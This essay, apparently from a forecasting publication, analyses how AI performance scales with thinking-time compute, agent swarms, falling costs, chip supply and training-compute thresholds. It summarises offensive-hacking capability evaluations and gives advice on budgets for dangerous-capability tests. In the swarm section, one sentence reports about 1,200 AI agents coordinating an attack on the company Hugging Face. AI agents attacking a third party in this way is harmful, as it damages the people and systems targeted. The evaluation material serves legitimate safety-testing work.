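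TerminalBench's gain was small because the token budget grew by only 37%. Its curve was about as steep as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench had nearly stopped rising with extra tokens. Even the steepest rates are well below the 30 points per tenfold increase that Ord found typical of reasoning models in the middle of their range. The rates are also uncertain, since gains varied widely between models and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

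On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones mostly kept improving at larger budgets. This could mean that newer models had gained compute extrapolation, but training on longer tasks would have the same effect.

Agents benefit from even larger budgets on security tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in its suite of short hacking exercises only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. All ten models tested were still improving at that point.

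A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues ran to 100 million tokens, three were still making progress at the end. The other two had stopped improving, the oldest (Claude Sonnet 4.5) at a low level and the newest (Claude Mythos Preview) with most of the steps complete.

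In MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not make on MirrorCode tasks that would take an engineer weeks.

AISI thinks more compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes. The HealthBench result fits this explanation. However, AISI's tests cover few tasks with slow or ambiguous feedback, such as running a business or planning a scientific project, so we know little about how performance scales with compute on those tasks.

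### AI tokens and human hours

A person who works ten times as long on a problem usually gets further, so a fair test of long-running agents is whether they gain as much from ten times the tokens. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that the evaluation group METR introduced in 2024, human experts gained more from extra hours than AI agents did. METR (2026) cites that work to support its view that agents' performance still levels off sooner than people's on most tasks, though it adds that this could change.

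Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that an agent's total token use can rise because it takes on larger tasks or because it uses more tokens on tasks of the same size. If a ten-hour task takes ten times as many tokens as a one-hour task, the agent is doing more work, as a person would, but if it takes 50 times as many, the agent is getting worse returns than a person. Redwood Research expects agents to scale as well as people up to a certain task length, after which each further increase would take ever more compute. Better models would raise that length. The chart illustrating this uses invented data.

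AISI's estimates of 80% time horizons allow a rough check. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. On short hacking exercises, raising the token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the horizon of the best models about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. Another recent model's horizon grew sixfold, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. If these trends are power laws, a model needs roughly three times as many tokens to handle tasks twice as long, while a person needs only twice as much time, because task length is measured in human working time.

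A second AISI result looks more favourable to the agents. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 78 hacking exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, or somewhat more slowly, with a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. AISI gives the example of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Those figures rise much faster than the fitted exponent implies. Even with an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week would take only 40 times as many tokens as an hour.

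The minimum comes from the luckiest or most efficient run by any model and excludes tasks that no agent solved, while the time horizon requires success four times out of five. The horizon is therefore more relevant to a buyer who needs reliable work, and by that measure agents still gain less from extra tokens than people gain from extra time.

Both results also imply that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. A benchmark curve can therefore rise smoothly with the budget because each increase lets the agent finish a few more long tasks, even if extra tokens don't help with tasks it could already attempt in full. This effect is smaller for the typical scores in earlier sections, where each question takes a similar amount of work.

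### Many agents at once

A developer can also use more compute by running several agents in parallel. The simplest way is to let them work separately and keep the best result, which is repeated sampling with longer attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed token budget among several shorter runs worked best on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. It worked least well on tasks where an agent builds something gradually, such as a software project, because each new run starts over.

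Agents that communicate can divide the work instead. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes how OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. Tillman treats the number of agents as another kind of compute that a model can learn to use, so a model could in principle extrapolate from small training groups to much larger ones.

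Economists have a simple formula for the returns to adding workers, which Ord applied to AI agents in 2026. In this formula, n agents work n^λ times as fast as one, where λ is 1 if they never get in each other's way and lower if they duplicate work or wait for each other. Understanding AI reports that Ord estimated λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to estimates for human teams.

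| Agents | Speed at λ = 0.5 | Total work | Speed at λ = 0.7 | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times | 3 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 631 times | 16 times |

(Total work is the number of agent-hours compared with one agent working alone.)

On this account, a group of agents reaches a result sooner but uses more compute. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit that pattern. According to Understanding AI, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. Given two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up with more time.

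In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that adding agents helps even less with solving harder problems than with finishing sooner. He thinks the best evidence from larger groups shows logarithmic returns at most, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same gain or a smaller one. This is compatible with Ord's estimate, because a group could work 25 times as fast as one agent and still fail on the same problems.

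Researchers from Microsoft and UC Berkeley found a possible exception in September 2026. Understanding AI reports that on some benchmarks, the researchers' teams of agents scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and that every agent working alone failed at one task. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress. The study covered only a few tasks, so it is unclear how often teams can do things that a single agent cannot.

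Communication limits the useful size of a group of agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face through a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages according to Pathways AI. If each message were 50 tokens long, reading them all would take 3.5 million tokens, several times GPT-5.6 Sol's context window. Agents in a large group therefore have to work from summaries of each other's work. Splitting a task among agents gets around the limit on any one agent's context, but the summaries lose details, much as compaction does.

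Large groups can also settle on the wrong answer. In a game studied by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard, each agent sees only part of a national flag, and the group must agree on the country. Mreža's Croatian article *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that 16 agents did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into subgroups whose members confirmed each other's guesses. The best number will differ for tasks that don't require consensus.

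Practical projects have also had trouble with long tasks. Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* how the coding company Cursor had a large group of agents build a web browser from scratch over a long run. The browser worked as a proof of concept but was far from polished.

### Proofs that took days

Some recent results in mathematics came from runs that lasted for days. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. If the company had stopped the run after a day, it would have had no proof, so runs of this length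 can be worthwhile.

However, we can infer very little about the rate of return from one success. If the system had the same chance of finding the proof in every hour of the run, a discovery after three days would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average search time of anything from 0.8 to 118 days. Under that assumption, three separate one-day runs would have been as likely to succeed as one three-day run. The result therefore doesn't show that the third day's work built on the first two, which compute extrapolation would require. We also don't know how many equally long runs on similar problems found nothing, because failed runs are rarely reported.

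OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, has the same limitation on a larger scale. Naam reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it at once for 88 hours, which adds up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century. If Ord's range for λ applied to this much larger group and stronger model, one agent working alone would have needed between one and six years.

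Nobody has tested this. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but the company had not run the experiment because of the cost. He attributed less than a tenth of the result to using many agents and most of it to the strength of the model. To measure how much results improve with more time or more agents, researchers would have to run the same model on many problems of similar difficulty, vary the time limit and the number of agents, and count the failures as well as the proofs.

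## Forecasting the returns to thinking time

Forecasters can use a thinking-time curve to estimate how much more compute a higher score takes today and how soon falling costs will make that score affordable. A few measurements on the right task are enough for a rough estimate of the compute. Predicting when the score becomes affordable also requires an estimate of how fast costs fall, and published estimates vary widely.

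### From a few measurements to a price

Suppose a company's model fixes 40% of its software bugs for $1 of compute per bug, and the company wants to know what it would cost to fix 70%.

A software team forecasting these returns should start with a sample of its own bugs, because the gain from thinking time varies so much between tasks. Ord suggests in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that longer thinking helps most on tasks where people also need a long time or methodical reasoning, and where someone can check the answer objectively.

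The company then runs the model at several budgets, spaced by a constant factor and with the same tools and instructions each time. The cost should include any checking or voting. Next, it fits a slope. If the odds of success grow as compute to the power b, then

compute multiple = (target odds / current odds)^(1/b)

The odds are 0.67 at 40% and 2.33 at 70%, 3.5 times as high. With b = 0.6, the typical value for reasoning models in the middle of their range, the company needs 3.5^(1/0.6), or about 8, times the compute. Fixing 70% of the bugs would cost about $8 per bug. The multiple would be 6 if b were 0.7 and 12 if it were 0.5.

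This calculation assumes that the curve can rise to 100%. If it levels off lower, the company can replace the odds with score/(ceiling − score), but the ceiling is hard to measure. The table shows three curves that agree at 10 cents and $1.

| Ceiling | Score at $0.10 | Score at $0.32 | Score at $1 | Cost of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.3% | 25.0% | 40% | $8 |
| 80% | 14.3% | 25.5% | 40% | $19 |
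| 72% | 14.3% | 25.8% | 40% | $116 |

At 32 cents the curves differ by less than one percentage point. Even a test on 1,000 bugs has a standard error of about 1.4 points at that score, which is too large to distinguish them. The company would learn more from a few runs at $5 or $10 than from many more runs at $1 or less.

The last step is to allow for falling costs. If the cost of a fixed score falls tenfold a year, a score that costs $8 today will cost $1 in about 11 months. If it falls 73-fold a year, the wait is about 6 months. Errors in the slope affect the wait less than they affect the estimate of today's price. At a tenfold yearly fall, the wait is about 9 months if the score costs $6 today and 13 months if it costs $12.

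### How fast the cost of a fixed score falls

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report written with Luke Emberson, gives the most thorough recent estimate. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains the method, which is to find the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

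Prices can fall much faster in individual cases. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, highlights the report's example of a 75% score on the GPQA Diamond science questions. This score cost about $0.30 per question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series in January 2025, and about $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026. The price fell 725-fold in under 18 months, or at least 80-fold a year.

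How fast costs fall depends on the subject and on how new the capability is. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, costs in the report fell by 39% to 43% a quarter for games and by 50% to 52% for mathematics, which is 7- to 9-fold and 16- to 19-fold a year. The cost of matching a record score falls by about 66% a quarter at first, then by 32% a quarter after two years. One explanation in the report is that developers can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from lower profit margins rather than from needing less compute.

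Ruiloba Portilla's estimate uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cost of the cheapest model that had reached each of several index levels, multiplying the price per output token by the number of tokens the model used. The median fall in cost was 73-fold a year. An average weighted toward the most precisely fitted trends was 32,000-fold, because the expensive early model o1 distorted the trend at one level. Without that level, the weighted average was 27-fold.

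| Estimate | Fall in cost per year | Time for an eightfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, rough estimate from February 2026 | 5- to 10-fold | 11 to 16 months |
| Roodman, average | 13-fold | 10 months |
| Roodman, newly reached scores | 75-fold | 6 months |
| Roodman, scores reached two years earlier | 5-fold | 16 months |
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | 73-fold | 6 months |
| Ruiloba Portilla, average without the outlier | 27-fold | 8 months |

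Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that token prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, with the price of matching GPT-4 on expert-level science questions falling 40-fold a year.

Token prices alone can be misleading because models differ in how many tokens they use, and a model with cheap tokens may use a lot of them. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 reached o4-mini's score with less than an eighth of the tokens, but each token cost more. Epoch AI estimates that the total cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

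A buyer who always wants the best model may see no fall in price. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, but show almost no trend for flagship models. The company in the example can use the rates in the table only if it is willing to switch to whichever model reaches 70% most cheaply.

### Ord's guess about ARC-AGI-1

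In January 2025, Ord made a forecast of this kind that we can now check. The preview of o3 had scored 88% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at what Ord estimated was $3,000 per task, about a thousand times what a person would charge. In the Forethought article, he used Epoch AI's estimates that better algorithms reduced the compute needed about threefold a year and that compute got 1.4 times cheaper each year. Together these reduce the cost fourfold a year, so a thousandfold fall would take five years. His best guess was that AI systems would take years, but fewer than six, to beat 88% at human cost.

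By December 2025 the cost was already close to the human level. ARC Prize measured a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per task, according to a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Ord had used $3 as the human cost, and ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. ARC Prize estimated the preview's cost at $4,500 per task, so the cost fell about 390-fold in one year.

In the first half of 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.5% for $0.91. This took less than a year and a half, within Ord's upper limit of six years. Even measured from Ord's starting figure of $3,000, the cost fell more than 3,000-fold in that time, or over 200-fold a year.

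One reason is that the starting price was unusually high, because the preview had made over a thousand attempts at each task. Later models reached the same score without so many attempts. Ord also based his rate mainly on progress in training, and he warned that progress in test-time compute might be faster or slower.

The average rate in Epoch AI's newer report, 13-fold a year, would still have been too slow, since a thousandfold fall would take 2.7 years. At the rate for newly reached scores, it would take 1.6 years, which is much closer. A forecaster should therefore expect a faster fall for a score that only the best model has just reached than for one first reached two years ago.

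### Other ways forecasts fail

Saturated benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-1 are no longer useful for forecasting. In November 2026, the comparison site AnotherWrapper listed the same ARC-AGI-1 score for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, although GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 13 times as much. Someone fitting a curve to such results might wrongly conclude that paying more doesn't improve performance.

Forecasts can also fail when the test setup changes. GPT-6 Astra seemed to be levelling off near 63% in the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup but scored above 96% when it could keep its earlier reasoning, so a forecast based on the standard setup would have been far too low. Scores from different setups therefore belong on separate curves, even for the same model.

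Returns to thinking time are also difficult to forecast for work that is hard to check. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord argues that benchmark progress has become less representative of other abilities because developers train reasoning models mainly on tasks with checkable answers. Results from HealthBench support his concern, since scores on its medical questions hardly rose with budgets hundreds of times larger than usual. A company that wants better legal advice or business strategy therefore cannot assume that extra thinking time will help as much as it does in mathematics. It needs experts to grade answers produced at different budgets, ideally without knowing each answer's budget.

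Costs may also be falling more slowly for ordinary work than on benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks but are more brittle elsewhere. A cheap model that matches an expensive one on GPQA Diamond may not match it at fixing a company's bugs, so the company should repeat its own test before switching.

### Will thinking time stay expensive?

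Ord argues that the move from training to thinking time creates a lasting expense, because someone has to pay for thinking time with every answer. If a new ability requires a hundred times as much thinking, the first systems with it could cost up to a hundred times as much to run as if the ability had come from training. In the governance essay, Forethought adds that the first human-level systems might for a time cost more than human workers.

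Ord has also suggested that the cost of AI agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. But in the discussion of his essays, he says that METR's limited data gave him only weak evidence of a noisy trend.

Epoch AI replies that the high cost of any particular task is temporary. Ord compared agents that were all among the best available when they were released, so his comparison leaves out how much cheaper the same ability became later. Developers can train smaller models on a larger model's reasoning, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better chips with more efficient software. If building a complex web interface cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the lower end of Epoch AI's range, a fivefold yearly fall, the price would be $10,000 after one year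 and $2,000 after two.

Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow, because models probably need some minimum size to have strong general abilities. In the later report, prices fell more slowly for older scores, which is consistent with this but could also mean that prices start with a large markup.

Redwood Research objects to treating every increase in cost as a problem. For example, if a person earns $100 an hour, one agent might do one-hour tasks for $10 and its successor ten-hour tasks for $100. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but both agents cost a tenth as much as the person, so developers could repeat this kind of progress and the agents would still be economical. If the successor instead cost $500 per task, the agents' cost would have risen from 10% to 50% of the person's, and another fivefold increase in that percentage would make them more expensive than the person.

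Redwood Research therefore proposes plotting an agent's abilities against its cost as a fraction of the human cost. Its informed guess is that most progress in 2025 came from models that could do larger tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost. It thinks the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a likely exception, because some of the key advances there probably used much more compute relative to human cost.

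The fraction can also rise when a single model gets a larger budget. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, 20 times as many tokens let the best models handle tasks about seven times as long, so the fraction rose almost threefold. This does not contradict Redwood Research's claim, which is about successive models.

The cost of a task also depends on the required reliability. In one simple model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with length measured by the time a person would take. An agent that completes 70-minute tasks half the time would then complete one-minute tasks 99% of the time, since 0.5^(1/70) is 0.99. If the longer tasks cost $100, Ord calculates that the shorter ones should cost about $1.43. However, he cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. Its estimates of the task length that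 agents can complete with 99% reliability differ from METR's by a factor of 20, so forecasts of what highly reliable work will cost are very uncertain.

The price data clearly support Epoch AI's view that a given ability does not stay expensive. But a company that always needs the newest abilities will keep paying the highest prices for long reasoning, and the flat flagship prices in Du's data suggest that this cost has not been falling. Total spending can also rise while the price of each answer falls, if people ask for more answers or harder ones.

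### Limits on supply

A single customer can buy eight times as much thinking time today, but all customers can do this at once only if there are enough chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world could generate with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of total AI computing power in late 2025. It assumes that all these chips run a model like Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

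Output capacity depends heavily on how much text the model has to read. Processing a long input takes a lot of computation, and for every new token the chip also has to fetch stored information about all the earlier text from memory. Going from 8,000 to 128,000 input tokens cuts capacity from 20 billion output tokens per second to 500 million.

Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second by extending reported token use at Meta and Apple to all software engineers who use AI daily. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, while capacity has grown 3.4-fold. If both rates continued, the ratio of demand to supply would grow 2.9-fold each year. The table shows how long demand would take to catch up with supply.

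| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Capacity per second | With the low demand estimate | With the high demand estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | Already short |

The range is too wide to give a useful date, but it shows that long agent tasks are likely to run into limits first. The estimate leaves out more than half of the world's AI computing power, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models serving current demand are. Many of the tokens may come from models much smaller than Kimi K2.6.

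Computing power showed signs of scarcity in 2026. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that the rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, had risen by around 30% since November, and that the three large memory-chip makers had already sold most of their 2026 supply. Anthropic reduced usage limits at peak hours, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity for running agents would take about 16 months to grow eightfold, and at 3.4-fold a year it would take about 20. If every user wanted the 70% setting in the earlier example and models became no more efficient, the wait would therefore be longer than the 10 or 11 months that typical price trends suggest.

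Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. If each agent spent eight times as long on a task, the same chips would complete an eighth as many tasks. The value of the other work those chips could do may therefore limit thinking time.

### Capability tests at a single budget

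A capability test run at one compute budget measures one point on the curve of performance against compute. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 40% of the time with $1 of compute, a user who spends $8 may succeed 70% of the time with the same model. A very low score can be even more misleading. Agents needed at least 10 million tokens for some of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, so they would have failed those exercises in a test that stopped at one million.

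Testers can choose a budget by estimating how much a capable attacker would spend and how long the result must stay valid. Suppose an attacker would spend $100 per attempt and the next tests are a year away. If costs fall tenfold a year, $100 will then buy what costs $1,000 now, so the tests should include some runs at $1,000. At the 73-fold rate, some runs would have to go up to $7,300.

This margin covers what attackers could do with the cheapest model available next year, which will probably be a new one. The cost of running the model under test falls more slowly. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and nothing else changes, that cost would take about six years to fall eightfold. But users of an open-weight model can improve the software around it or train it further, and either could raise its score at any budget.

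High-budget tests are expensive, so testers have to choose between a few large runs and many small ones. When asked about this in the discussion, Ord had no firm advice on the best mix, but he thought the compute available for safety tests was probably growing faster than organisations could add staff. One option is to run every task at low and medium budgets and a random sample at a very high one. The smaller runs show how quickly scores rise with budget, and the largest ones show whether the curve has levelled off. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

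### Rules based on training compute

Some rules use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order revoked in January 2025 set one of 10^26. These rules work best if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do, and thinking time makes it a less reliable one.

In the governance essay, Forethought offers a rule of thumb based on earlier estimates of the exchange rate:

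effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra test-time compute

With 10,000 times the usual test-time compute, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26.8, well above both thresholds. Ord notes that many methods level off long before this point. A model at GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in its normal compute. The formula does not include a plateau, so it is better suited to increases of one or two orders of magnitude than to four or five.

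Regulators could count test-time compute towards the threshold, but the same model would then fall under the rule for some uses and not for others. Ord also considers a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. The rule would then still depend on the model and not its use, though regulators would need to define which kinds of training count.

Ruiloba Portilla thinks training thresholds are still useful because models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. However, he measured the exchange rate at only one point in time, and there was too little public data to tell whether it is changing. He recommends continuing to track it so that regulators can adjust the thresholds.

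He is more worried about a less direct way around the thresholds. A developer can let a model think for a long time, keep its best answers, and use them to train a better model of similar size, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its own searches. Those answers are getting cheaper to produce. We cannot tell from public data how far companies have taken this, but a rule that counts only the final training run would miss the compute used to generate the answers.

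Better training methods also make a fixed threshold less reliable. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the old US threshold would not have covered them, even at ordinary thinking budgets. A regulator could instead use training compute to decide which models to test, and base stricter requirements on how those models perform at several thinking budgets.
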